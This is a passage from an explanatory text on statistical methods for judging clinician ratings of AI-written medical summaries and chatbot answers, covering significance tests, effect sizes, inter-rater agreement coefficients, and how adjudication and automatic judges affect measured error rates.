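The test rejects the null hypothesis for the cardiopulmonary note because 23 people guessing independently would rarely split 18 to 5. Some of the 18 may still have guessed and been lucky, so the result does not show that all 18 could tell the difference.

A model in a guide to taste tests from the R Project, which maintains free statistics software, assumes that some assessors always recognise the difference and the rest always guess. Half of the guessers are right on average, so if a share d of the panel can tell the difference, the expected share of correct answers is d + (1 − d)/2. The cardiopulmonary result fits a panel in which 13 raters could tell and ten guessed, five of them correctly. The corresponding figures are 17 and six for the oncology note, and 19 and four for the psychiatric note. These estimates are very rough. Putting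 the ends of the exact interval for the cardiopulmonary note into the same formula gives a range of about three to about 20 raters who could tell.

The model doesn't allow for raters who have a reason to choose the other text. The five people who picked the revision may have been guessing, but they may also have found an error that the others missed, or understood "more hallucinated" to mean worse errors rather than more of them. The published totals don't rule out the possibility that all four raters with an MBBS were among the five.

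The binomial test also does not show that the raters responded to hallucination, because any feature that makes people favour one text will produce a lopsided vote. In the appendix example, the draft has 138 words and the revision has 75. The draft is also clumsier, with eight of its ten sentences beginning "The patient" or "The patient's". A rater who skipped the source note and picked the longer or more awkward text would have been marked correct. Researchers could rule out this explanation by asking raters to copy out the unsupported words, as Agarwal and colleagues did, and counting a choice as correct only if the rater found a real error.

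The calculation also depends on the raters answering independently. The paper doesn't report how the raters were recruited or whether any of them worked together. Suppose that 22 raters split 18 to 4, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.004. If they were 11 pairs who had filled in the survey together, there were only 11 separate decisions, split 9 to 2, and the p-value is 0.065.

### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

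Severity ratings contain more information than a choice between two summaries because they show how much worse the rater thought one was. The ratings are paired because the same person rates both summaries. Taking the difference between the two ratings removes much of the effect of a rater being harsh or lenient.

Piya and Beheshti used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses both the direction and the relative size of the differences. Here is an invented example with seven raters.

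| Rater | Draft | Revision | Difference | Rank of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | +3 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | +2 | 3.5 |
| C | 4 | 3 | +1 | 1.5 |
| D | 5 | 1 | +4 | 6 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 0 | none |
| F | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1.5 |
| G | 4 | 2 | +2 | 3.5 |

The test goes as follows:

1. Subtract each rater's score for the revision from the score for the draft.
2. Drop anyone whose difference is zero, in this case Rater E. (Some versions of the test treat zeros differently.)
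3. Rank the remaining differences by size, ignoring the plus and minus signs. Equal sizes share the average of their ranks, so C and F each get 1.5 instead of 1 and 2.
4. Add up the ranks of the positive differences, which come to 19.5, and of the negative ones, which come to 1.5.

If the revision made no difference, each of the six remaining differences would be as likely to be negative as positive. That gives 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns of signs. The negative ranks add up to 1.5 or less in only three of these patterns: when no difference is negative, when only C's is negative, and when only F's is negative. The one-sided p-value is 3/64, or 0.047, and the two-sided value is 0.094.

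A sign test on the same ratings would count only how many raters scored the draft as worse, which was five of six. Seven of the 64 possible patterns of signs are at least as favourable to the revision, so the one-sided p-value is 0.109. The Wilcoxon test gives a smaller p-value because it also ranks the differences by size, and the only rater who disagreed did so by a single point.

Piya and Beheshti chose the Wilcoxon signed-rank test because the steps on an ordinal scale need not be equal, but the test's extra sensitivity depends on assuming that differences between scores can be ranked by size. The test gives a fall from 5 to 3 the same rank as a fall from 3 to 1, and ranks both above a fall from 2 to 1. If raters use a 5 only for errors that could kill someone, a fall from 5 to 4 may matter more to them than a fall from 3 to 1, and the ranks would be in the wrong order. The sign test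 avoids this problem because it ignores the size of the differences.

### The rank-biserial effect size

With enough raters, even a tiny difference in severity can be statistically significant, so researchers also report an effect size. A common one for paired ratings is the rank-biserial correlation. It is 1 if every rater who scored the two texts differently rated the draft as worse, −1 if they all rated the revision as worse, and 0 if the ranked differences in each direction balance.

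Statistics How To's *Rank-Biserial Correlation* gives the usual formula, which Kerby proposed in 2014. It divides the positive and negative rank sums each by the total of all ranks, then subtracts one share from the other. In the invented example, the ranks total 21, so the effect size is 19.5/21 − 1.5/21 = 0.857. The documentation page *rank_biserial function*, for an R package, describes the same calculation.

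The formula in the AgenticSum paper has the same name but leaves out the ranks. If n₊ raters scored the draft as worse and n₋ scored the revision as worse, the effect size is

(n₊ − n₋) / (n₊ + n₋)

In the example, this gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.667. The usual version can also be lower than the paper's. If Rater F had scored the draft 1 and the revision 5, perhaps after noticing a dangerous error in the revision, the usual version would fall from 0.857 to 0.476, but the paper's version would stay at 0.667.

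An advantage of the simpler formula is that readers can work backwards from the effect size to the raters' scoring. For the psychiatric note, the effect size is 0.905. With at most 23 raters, the only fraction the formula can produce that rounds to 0.905 is 19/21, so 20 raters scored the draft as worse, one scored the revision as worse, and two scored them the same. For the oncology note, 0.909 must be 20/22, so 21 raters scored the draft as worse, one scored the revision as worse, and one scored them the same.

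The cardiopulmonary value of 0.800 fits two splits, either 18 to 2 with three ties or 9 to 1 with 13 ties. The second is impossible given the average scores, which imply that the 23 raters' scores fell by about 42 points in total from draft to revision. Nine raters could account for at most 36 of those points.

| Note | Picked the draft in the forced choice | Scored the draft as worse | Scored the revision as worse | Same score |
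|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric | 21 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Cardiopulmonary | 18 | 18 | 2 | 3 |
| Oncology | 20 | 21 | 1 | 1 |

This assumes that the published formula produced the published numbers. If the authors' software used the ranks instead, other splits are possible.

A two-sided sign test on these counts, which ignores the size of each difference, gives p-values of about 0.00002 for the psychiatric note, 0.0004 for the cardiopulmonary note and 0.00001 for the oncology note. The severity results are therefore significant at the published level of 0.001 even if the steps on the severity scale are unequal.

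The effect sizes are large, as the paper says, but they measure how consistently raters favoured the revision, not how much safer it was. If all 23 raters had given the draft a 2 and the revision a 1, the effect size would have been 1, the maximum. The formula also excludes ties, and dividing by all 23 raters would lower the three values to 0.83, 0.70 and 0.87.

### Two answers from the same rater

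The same raters made the forced choice and gave the severity ratings, reading the same texts in the same sitting, so the two results are not separate confirmations that the revisions were better. A rater who misread the source note would probably have got both answers wrong. A rater who had just named the draft as the more hallucinated summary would probably also give it the higher severity score, if only to be consistent.

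The cardiopulmonary counts fit this explanation exactly. Of the 23 raters, 18 picked the draft and five picked the revision. Eighteen scored the draft as worse, three scored the two summaries as equal, and two scored the revision as worse. The 18 who scored the draft as worse could be the same 18 who picked it. If so, the ratings add nothing about which summary was worse, yet the sign test on the ratings gives a p-value of 0.0004 and the test on the choices gives 0.011. The ratings look like stronger evidence only because the sign test drops the three tied raters, whereas the forced choice made every rater choose one summary.

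The oncology results show that the two questions are not quite the same. The draft was picked as having more hallucination by 20 raters, but 21 gave it the higher severity score. At least one person must therefore have picked the revision and then rated the draft as more severe. This may have been a slip, or the rater may have judged that the revision had more errors but the draft had worse ones, as with the two arthritis summaries.

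The severity ratings add an estimate of the size of the difference, which a count of choices cannot provide. On the oncology note, severity fell by an average of 2.17 points on a scale that spans four. But multiplying the two p-values, or counting both results as support for the same conclusion, would treat one panel of 23 as if it were two. Pooling the three notes has the same problem, because the 59 correct choices out of 69 came from only 23 people.

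Researchers who want two independent results can divide the panel at random and ask one half for choices and the other half for ratings. It would also help to show each rater in the second half only one summary of each note, so that the scores could not simply reflect a comparison. This removes the pairing that makes the Wilcoxon test sensitive, so the design needs many more raters.

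## Measuring agreement between raters

Raters agree on an item when they give it the same label or score. Researchers report agreement because a label is of little use for judging an AI system if it depends on which clinician read the text. Most agreement statistics correct for the agreement expected by chance, but they define it differently, so the same labels can score 0.22 on one statistic and 0.94 on another.

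### Percent agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. With a larger panel, researchers can calculate the share of all possible pairs of raters that match. This is often lower than the majority's share of the panel. On Piya and Beheshti's cardiopulmonary note, for example, the raters split 18 to 5. The 23 raters form 23 × 22 / 2 = 253 pairs. The 18 in the majority form 153 matching pairs and the other five form 10, so 163 pairs, or 64%, agree. If each rater had chosen by coin toss, 50% of pairs would agree on average.

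Percent agreement also depends on how finely researchers divide the text. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, split 104 AI-written summaries into 3,786 short statements, or about 36 per summary. Suppose two clinicians each flag one statement in a 36-statement summary as false, but choose different statements. Their agreement is 100% if researchers compare judgments of the whole summary, because both clinicians think it contains an error. It is still 94% (34 of 36) if researchers compare judgments of each statement, although the clinicians flagged no error in common.

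### Cohen's kappa

Now suppose two clinicians check the same 100 sentences for hallucinations, with these results:

| | Clinician B flags | Clinician B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A flags | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Clinician A clears | 3 | 93 | 96 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 94 of the 100 sentences. But each clears nearly all of them, so they would agree on most even if each flagged four at random. The probability that both would flag a given sentence is then 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, and the probability that both would clear it is 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216. Their expected agreement is the sum, 92.3%.

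Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, Po, with the expected agreement, Pe:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa here is (0.94 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or 0.22. The clinicians agreed 94% of the time, which is 1.7 percentage points more than the 92.3% expected from random flagging, out of a possible 7.7. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the same agreement as random labelling, and a negative value means less.

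If hallucinations had been much more common, the same 94% agreement would have given a far higher kappa. Suppose the clinicians both flag 47 sentences, both clear 47, and again each flag three alone. Expected agreement falls to 50%, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.88.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who sort items into categories. For ordered categories, such as severity levels, researchers often use weighted kappa, which treats close ratings as partial agreement. With quadratic weights, a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

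### Coefficients for other kinds of data

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels, provided every item has the same number of ratings. Po becomes the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. To get Pe, we square each category's share of all the panel's labels and add up the squares.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between labels for the same item. De is the average disagreement between any two labels from the pool of all labels. Researchers choose how to measure disagreement, so alpha works for both categories and numerical scales. It can also handle missing ratings.

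Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in 2008. It uses the same formula as kappa but a different Pe, based on the idea that raters guess only on items they find hard. If π is the share of labels in a category and there are q categories, then

Pe = sum of π(1 − π) over all categories, divided by (q − 1)

With two categories, the expected agreement in AC1 is 2π(1 − π). For the 100 sentences, it is 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.077, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077), or 0.94. As one label becomes rarer, the expected agreement falls towards 0 in AC1 but rises towards 1 in kappa.

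The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores. A common version is

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + remaining variance)

Item variance comes from real differences between the texts, and rater variance comes from some raters being harsher than others. The absolute-agreement version of the ICC includes rater variance, while the consistency version leaves it out. Suppose one rater scores four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The consistency ICC is 1 because the raters differ by a constant amount. The absolute-agreement ICC is 0.77. Ordinary kappa is −0.23 because the raters never give the same score and all disagreements count equally, regardless of size.

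The ICC is easiest to use when every rater scores every item. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) appears to have used such a design. Four clinicians judged AI-written health summaries for 31 people on five questions, with each person's summary produced in three ways. The paper reports 1,860 ratings, which is the total expected if every clinician answered every question about every summary.

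The definition of the ICC does not involve guessing. The ICC is about 0 when two scores for the same text are no more alike than scores for different texts, and estimates can fall below 0. It also depends on which texts are rated. If the raters' inconsistency contributes a variance of 0.5, the ICC is 0.75 for a very varied set of summaries with an item variance of 1.5, but only 0.29 for a uniform set with an item variance of 0.2. The bad summaries that Croxford and colleagues deliberately produced would therefore have tended to raise their ICC.

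We can calculate all these measures for the 100 sentences if we code a flag as 1 and a clearance as 0 for the ICC.

| Measure | Data it suits | What agreement by chance means | Value for the 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two raters, or all pairs on a panel | No correction | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, categories | Each rater labels at random, at their own usual rates | 0.22 |
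| Fleiss' kappa | Larger panels, categories, equal numbers of ratings | Everyone labels at random, at the panel's overall rates | 0.22 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, categories or scales, missing ratings allowed | Labels come at random from the pool of all labels | 0.22 |
| AC1 | Two or more raters, categories | Raters guess only on hard items | 0.94 |
| ICC, one rater | Numerical scores | Scores for the same item are no more alike than scores for different items | 0.22 |

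Kappa, alpha and the ICC give almost the same result here, but AC1 gives a very different one.

### Rare errors and the dispute over kappa

Hallucinations are often rare when raters judge individual sentences. Asgari and colleagues, for example, found them in only 1.47% of sentences. When errors are rare, raters often agree on nearly every item but still have a low kappa, which researchers call the prevalence paradox.

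The best argument for AC1 is that kappa can fall even when the raters are just as accurate. Suppose two clinicians independently label 95% of sentences correctly, whether or not a sentence contains an error. They will agree on 90.5% of sentences in any text. If half the sentences contain errors, kappa and AC1 are both 0.81. If 4% do, kappa is 0.40 and AC1 is 0.89. A researcher who compares kappas from two studies could easily mistake a panel whose texts had fewer errors for a careless one.

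Defenders of kappa can reply that a flag is less trustworthy when errors are rare. In the text with 4% errors, each of these clinicians flags an average of 8.6 sentences in 100, and only 3.8 of those contain an error. The clinicians are as accurate as before, but most of their flags are now false alarms. If the study's purpose is to find hallucinations, a low kappa is a fair indication that individual flags are unreliable.

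AC1 can also be high when raters find none of the same errors. In the following table, each clinician flags four of 100 sentences, and only the overlap changes.

| Flagged by both | Flagged by each alone | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 98% | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 3 | 94% | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 4 | 92% | −0.04 | 0.91 |

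Two clinicians who each flagged four sentences at random would get an AC1 of about 0.92. A coefficient that is supposed to correct for chance should not be this high for random ratings.

AC1 can be high even when raters agree little about which items to reject. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), Yan, Ji and colleagues had two physicians check a sample of the medical cases and grading criteria they had collected for testing language models. One physician approved 97.95% of the patient descriptions and the other approved all of them, with an AC1 of 0.979. Because the second physician rejected nothing, the two agreed on no rejections, and kappa is 0 if we count each judgment as approval or rejection. For the grading criteria, the approval rates were 95.9% and 91.1% and AC1 was 0.891, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.2. If the physicians read the material carefully, the high approval rates are good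 evidence that most of it was sound, but little evidence that the physicians could recognise the same bad items.

Kappa can also be high when errors are uncommon. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, had five clinicians judge 252 chatbot answers about diabetic kidney disease. A majority judged only 30 answers (11.9%) potentially unsafe, yet Fleiss' kappa was 0.854, so the clinicians must have largely flagged the same answers.

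Kappa has a more serious weakness when errors are extremely rare, because one label can determine the result. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery* (2026), Karaca, Başer and colleagues had two surgeons judge 120 chatbot answers about complications of wisdom tooth surgery. Both surgeons marked the same single answer as potentially harmful. It first advised stopping the blood thinner warfarin immediately, and then mentioned consulting the prescribing doctor. The surgeons' kappa was a perfect 1.000. If one of them had missed that answer, kappa would have been 0, even though they would still have agreed on the other 119.

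On another question, both surgeons said the chatbot had recognised the complication in all 120 answers. Observed and expected agreement were both 1, so the formula for kappa became 0 divided by 0. Karaca and colleagues rightly reported that they could not estimate kappa and did not treat the result as proof of perfect reliability. The question was also easy, because some scenarios named the complication outright.

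For a study of rare hallucinations, kappa is more informative than AC1, but the counts are more informative than either because readers can use them to calculate agreement separately for flags and clearances. In the example with 100 sentences, the clinicians made eight flags between them, and two of these were on the same sentence, so agreement on flags is 2/8, or 25%. They made 192 clearances, of which 186 matched, so agreement on clearances is 97%.

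### Applying kappa to the 23 raters

When raters make a forced choice, the binomial test uses a fixed chance rate of one half. For kappa, the chance rate is calculated from the raters' labels, and the statistic measures whether the raters distinguish one item from another.

This difference gives Piya and Beheshti's study a Fleiss' kappa slightly below zero, even though the raters usually agreed. Across the three notes, raters chose the draft 59 times out of 69 (86%). Pairs of choices on the same note matched 83% of the time for the psychiatric note, 64% for the cardiopulmonary note and 76% for the oncology note, an average of 74.7%. But two choices drawn at random from all 69 would be expected to match 75.2% of the time, because most were for the draft. Fleiss' kappa is therefore (0.747 − 0.752) / (1 − 0.752), or −0.02.

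The raters did agree, but they gave mostly the same answer for every note, so there was almost no difference between notes for them to agree on. Even if 68 of the 69 choices had named the draft, kappa would have been −0.01, and if all 69 had, it would have been undefined.

The result also depends on how we code the choices. If we code them by system, as "draft" or "revision", the majority choice is the same for each note. Suppose the researchers had instead labelled the summaries 1 and 2, and the draft was Summary 1 for the psychiatric and oncology notes but Summary 2 for the cardiopulmonary note. The same votes would then be 46 for Summary 1 and 23 for Summary 2. Expected agreement would fall to 55.6%, kappa would rise to 0.43, and AC1 would fall from 0.66 to 0.54.

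Coding by screen position would be a mistake if each rater saw the summaries in a different random order, because "first" would mean the draft for some raters and the revision for others.

For forced choices between two texts, fixing expected agreement at one half, as in the binomial test, makes more sense. This gives a corrected agreement of (0.747 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.49, whichever way the summaries are labelled. Researchers should also report the vote on each note so that readers can calculate the other statistics.

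### When low agreement is not a paradox

Researchers can be too quick to blame a low kappa on prevalence. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), Won, Kook and Jo built a simulated patient that describes symptoms vaguely, as real patients often do. Three physicians judged whether its replies or an earlier simulator's were more realistic in 41 scenarios, with ties allowed. Fleiss' kappa was −0.06. Won, Kook and Jo attribute the low value to the prevalence paradox and describe the raw agreement as substantial.

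The raw agreement was low. The three pairs of physicians agreed in 29%, 34% and 42% of scenarios, and people choosing at random among three options would agree in 33%. AC1, which is supposed to solve the prevalence problem, was only 0.06. The paper also reports that at least two of the three physicians agreed in 70% of cases, but random choices would produce at least one match in 78%. Three people choosing at random among three options can produce 27 equally likely patterns, and all three choices differ in only six of them.

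Won and colleagues then looked only at the 19 scenarios in which one physician, a specialist in digestive diseases, had not answered "tie". AC1 rose to 0.48, and they concluded that the earlier disagreement reflected limits of specialty knowledge. But agreement between the other two physicians rose only from 41.5% to 42.1%. Most of the improvement came from dropping scenarios in which the specialist's tie had differed from the others' preferences.

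Scores that cluster in a narrow range can also produce a low coefficient. In *MedTutor* (Jang, Shangguan and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists rated AI-written teaching material from 1 to 5. For one language model's explanatory texts, they gave the same score 50% of the time and came within one point of each other 94% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was −0.228.

An invented example with two raters and ten texts shows how this can happen. Both raters give five of the texts a 4. On each of the other five, one gives a 4 and the other a 3. Their scores match on half the texts and never differ by more than a point. If disagreement is the squared difference between scores, Do is 0.5. The pool contains fifteen 4s and five 3s, so De is (2 × 15 × 5) / (20 × 19), or 0.395. Alpha is 1 − 0.5/0.395 = −0.27. It is negative because the raters never give a 3 to the same text, even though both rate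 all the texts as fairly good.

A constant difference in harshness has a similar effect. If one rater gave every text a 4 and the other gave every text a 3, alpha would be −0.9. The scores would still show that the texts were of middling to good quality, but they couldn't be used to find the worst ones.

Mixing different kinds of items can instead make agreement look better than it is. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to simulated users in a suicidal crisis. Three licensed clinicians independently judged whether replies met a list of written criteria. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.640 and their AC1 was 0.690, so the choice of coefficient makes little difference. But replies met about 5% of the criteria on safety disclaimers and about 90% of those on avoiding moralising, so pooling these criteria may have raised both coefficients.

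Suppose a test has equal numbers of these two kinds of criteria, and two clinicians mark them without reading the replies. Each passes a random 5% of the first kind and a random 90% of the second. They will agree on 90.5% of the first kind and 82% of the second, or 86% overall. Each passes 47.5% of all the criteria, so the agreement expected by chance is 50% and kappa is 0.72, even though kappa is 0 within each kind. This is a good reason to report agreement separately for each kind of criterion, though it doesn't mean that the clinicians in Rein and colleagues' study were guessing.

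### One rater or the average of the panel

An ICC can describe either a single rater's scores or the panel's average, which is more reliable because some individual errors cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula converts one into the other. For k raters,

average ICC = k × single ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × single ICC)

Yu and colleagues reported both. For accuracy, the ICC was 0.647 for one clinician and 0.902 for the average of five. The formula gives the same result:

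(5 × 0.647) / (1 + 4 × 0.647) = 3.235 / 3.588 = 0.902

Both numbers are valid, but they suit different uses. The higher one is relevant when researchers compare chatbots by the panel's average scores, as in this study. The lower one is a better guide for a hospital that plans to have one clinician check each text. The choice can also determine whether a study meets its own standard. Yu and colleagues treated an average ICC of at least 0.75 as acceptable, and all six of their scores met that threshold. For a single clinician, accuracy (0.647), empathy (0.552) and overall quality (0.678) would have fallen below it.

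Karaca and colleagues reported only the average ICC for their two surgeons' quality scores, which ranged from 0.904 to 0.930 for the four chatbots, but they said clearly that it was an average. Readers can therefore reverse the formula:

single ICC = average ICC / (k − (k − 1) × average ICC)

This gives 0.82 to 0.87 for one surgeon. The difference is small because there were only two raters and they agreed well.

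With a large panel, different agreement statistics can vary widely. In Deschepper and colleagues' study, 31 Belgian clinicians answered 94 questions about each summary's layout and content. The published ICC for all the answers is 0.945, but the median kappa between pairs of clinicians was only 0.36, with a range from 0.07 to 0.56. For content, where clinicians also chose the type of error, Fleiss' kappa was 0.221.

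Deschepper and colleagues attribute the gap partly to prevalence. Most answers were "yes", which in their view lowers kappa while the ICC stays high. Averaging across raters explains the gap better. With yes-or-no labels, a single-rater ICC is usually close to kappa even when one answer is rare, as with the 100 sentences. The paper doesn't specify which ICC it reports, but the gap disappears if we assume it is the ICC for the average of all 31 clinicians' ratings.

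| What the clinicians judged | Published ICC | Implied ICC for one clinician | Published kappa for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yes-or-no questions | 0.945 | 0.36 | 0.36 (median of pairs) |
| Layout | 0.961 | 0.44 | – |
| Content | 0.908 | 0.24 | 0.24 (Fleiss, for whether the content was correct) |
| Overall quality, 1 to 4 | 0.776 | 0.10 | – |

The close match in the first and third rows makes the assumption very plausible. If it is right, one clinician's overall rating would be almost no help in distinguishing better summaries from worse ones, while the average of 31 clinicians' ratings would be fairly reliable. A reader who saw only the ICC of 0.945 might reasonably but wrongly conclude that any one of these clinicians could rate the summaries reliably alone.

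The study's consensus figures are also higher than its pairwise agreement. For the median content question, 26 of 31 clinicians (83.9%) gave the same answer, which means only 72% of pairs agreed. Median consensus was lowest for questions about medication, at 69.4%.

### What counts as good agreement

Many papers describe coefficients in words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. They called agreement poor for kappas below 0, slight from 0 to 0.20, fair from 0.21 to 0.40, moderate from 0.41 to 0.60, substantial from 0.61 to 0.80, and almost perfect above 0.80. They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary.

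Researchers don't always use labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" consistently. Deschepper and colleagues describe their median kappa of 0.36 as moderate in the paper's summary and as generally low in the results, while on Landis and Koch's scale it is fair. Yu and colleagues call their kappa of 0.854 substantial, although it falls in the highest band of that scale. Jang and colleagues describe agreement as moderate to good on most tasks, but their detailed results for three radiologists list eight alphas, of which two are negative and only one is above 0.5.

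A larger problem is that researchers use the same words for different coefficients. Yan and colleagues call an AC1 above 0.8 "almost perfect", citing Landis and Koch, who wrote their scale for kappa. On that scale, the clinicians' agreement on the 100 sentences would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

Words such as "fair" and "moderate" also don't show how uncertain a coefficient is. If Clinician B had flagged one more of the sentences that only Clinician A flagged, kappa for the 100 sentences would have risen from 0.22 to 0.42, and the agreement would have gone from fair to moderate. A confidence interval would show this uncertainty.

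No single cut-off suits every study, because the consequences of disagreement differ. A kappa of 0.5 may be enough for comparing the style of two systems over hundreds of texts, where individual disagreements tend to even out. The same kappa would be worrying if each label decided whether a discharge summary went to a patient.

### Agreement after discussion

Raters often discuss their disagreements and settle on one final set of labels. This can correct simple oversights, but agreement on the final labels does not measure how well the raters agreed on their own, because the discussion is meant to remove disagreement.

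Suppose the two clinicians discuss the six sentences that only one of them flagged, and decide that all six contain hallucinations. They now agree on all 100 sentences, so kappa is 1. They could truthfully report that they identified seven hallucinations by consensus. Readers would probably not guess that only one of the seven had been found by both clinicians before the discussion, or that each had missed three. Hegselmann and colleagues avoided this problem by also publishing what each of their two students found before discussion.

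A majority vote can give the same false reassurance, because an odd number of raters will always produce a majority on a yes-or-no question.

Yu and colleagues limited discussion to a practice round, in which clinicians scored 30 answers, discussed their differences and agreed on how to apply the criteria. The clinicians then rated the 252 study answers independently, and the researchers locked those ratings before combining them. The researchers used the majority vote for the safety results but calculated kappa from the five original sets of labels. If raters overwrite their first answers during a discussion, researchers can't calculate kappa from the independent ratings unless they saved a copy beforehand.

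## Agreement and correctness: missed errors, adjudication and automatic judges

Suppose five clinicians check 20 discharge summaries, three of which give a wrong dose. All five flag the same two of those three and clear the other 18 summaries. They agree 100% of the time, and kappa, alpha and AC1 are all 1. If the researchers use the majority vote as their answer key, it will count the third wrong dose as correct, and every clinician will seem to have found all the errors.

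Each clinician's recall, the share of the errors that a rater finds, is really two thirds, but no agreement statistic can reveal this.

Five clinicians can all miss the same error more often than their average detection rate suggests, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose each clinician, working independently, has a 95% chance of catching each error in the easier half and a 25% chance for each in the harder half, an average of 60%. All five will miss 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the hard errors and almost none of the easy ones, so the panel will miss about 12% of all errors. If each clinician instead had a 60% chance of catching every error, the panel would miss 0.4⁵, or 1%.

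Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several language models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. For all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

### Finding errors in 541 chatbot answers

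Cecil and Freedman studied missed errors in 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. For 140 of these answers, they had told the chatbot to include a factual error. They split each answer at its line breaks, which gave about eight sections per answer.

The first-pass annotators were six AI researchers, six students training for medical professions and eight medical experts. They rated each answer as a whole and then marked errors section by section. Two or more annotators read each of 1,741 sections and all agreed that it contained a claim. In 77% of these sections, they also all agreed on whether there was an error, but they all saw one in only six. Alpha was 0.15.

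Cecil and Freedman then gave the sections to an automatic judge, OpenAI's GPT-5. They told it that errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one. It still flagged 389 sections in which no annotator had marked an error. The researchers combined these with 402 sections on which the annotators disagreed and eight that annotators had flagged but the judge had not. They also added 35 sections that should have contained a planted error but that neither the annotators nor the judge had flagged.

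Two groups of adjudicators each reviewed all 834 sections. The 21 medical experts, recruited as general practitioners and paid $130 an hour, relied on what they already knew. The 156 fact-checkers, paid about $30 an hour, had to look for a trustworthy source. The medical experts upheld an error in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596. Each group's decisions, combined with the sections on which the annotators and the judge had agreed, formed a separate answer key.

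In the table, precision is the share of a reader's flags that match the key. The first figure in each cell uses the medical experts' key and the second uses the fact-checkers' key.

| Reader | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One first-pass annotator, all groups | 21% / 20% | 87% / 75% |
| AI researchers | 37% / 35% | 90% / 75% |
| Students | 22% / 23% | 89% / 80% |
| Medical experts | 12% / 11% | 80% / 65% |
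| GPT-5 judge | 71% / 80% | 90% / 90% |

A single annotator therefore found about a fifth of the errors, and many of the missed ones mattered. On first reading, the medical adjudicators thought 35% of the disputed sections contained an error that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

The judge did much better, but a different answer key would have given it very low precision. A key limited to the sections on which all annotators agreed would have had six errors in 1,339 sections. The judge found five of those six, but its precision against this key was 2%. About 98 of every 100 flags would therefore have counted as false alarms, even though adjudicators upheld most of them.

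### Why the medical experts found the fewest errors

The medical experts' surprisingly low recall of 12% doesn't show that they knew less than the AI researchers. The AI researchers and students had to find at least one source for every answer, which was optional for the medical experts. People who look up a topic are more likely to notice a wrong number or recommendation, and Cecil and Freedman suggest that the experts relied more on memory. The groups also read different sections, which were not assigned at random, so some of the gap may come from the material.

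Some of the experts' misses may also be due to a change in the definition of an error between annotation and adjudication. The guidelines told annotators that they did not need to verify references, but the medical adjudicators could count an invented publication as a minor error. The adjudicators also received some comments about missing information, which annotators did not have to mark. Among the sections that medical adjudicators upheld, 21% had a comment about a citation and 22% had one about missing information. Removing all of these sections from the key would raise the experts' recall to at most about 21%, so the change of definition cannot explain most of their misses.

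How each group encountered the text probably mattered more. The first-pass experts read whole answers, and their guidelines said that many, if not most, sections would be accurate. The medical adjudicators read one short passage at a time and knew that an earlier reviewer might have found something wrong with it. They reported an error in 65% of the sections before reading any comments and in 85% afterwards, so they had spotted about three quarters of the errors they eventually accepted before seeing the comments. Doctors who read a long, mostly correct text from start to finish, as they would when signing an AI-written note, are in a situation closer to that of the first-pass experts.

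### How reliable were the adjudicators?

The adjudicators did not agree well either. Two medical experts judged 114 of the sections and gave the same verdict on 81%, but alpha was only 0.05. Two fact-checkers judged 203 sections and agreed on 67%, for an alpha of 0.15. Most of these sections contained errors, so the prevalence problem lowers both coefficients. The counts are still worrying, because the medical experts cleared sections 26 times between them but both cleared the same section only twice.

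Medical experts and fact-checkers disagreed with each other in about 27% of cases. One disagreement was over a chatbot's claim that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, could cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. The fact-checker called this a fabrication after finding no mention of it on the websites of major hospitals, but the medical expert accepted it as a possible complication.

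Two adjudicators can also reach the same verdict for conflicting reasons. Another answer said that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200% to 300% of the usual calories. The fact-checker marked an error after finding a hospital leaflet that put the extra need at 30% to 50%. The medical expert also marked an error, but for other mistakes in the section, and wrote that many children do need two to three times the usual amount.

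The comments may have influenced the adjudicators. A medical expert who had seen no error, or who needed to do more research, got a second question that began "Assuming the comments are correct". This wording makes it hard to reject a comment that is plausible but wrong. Experts who needed more research reported an error in all but two sections after reading the comments. Experts who had already reported an error did not get the second question. The comments could therefore easily add errors to the key, but they could remove one only if the expert went back and changed the first answer.

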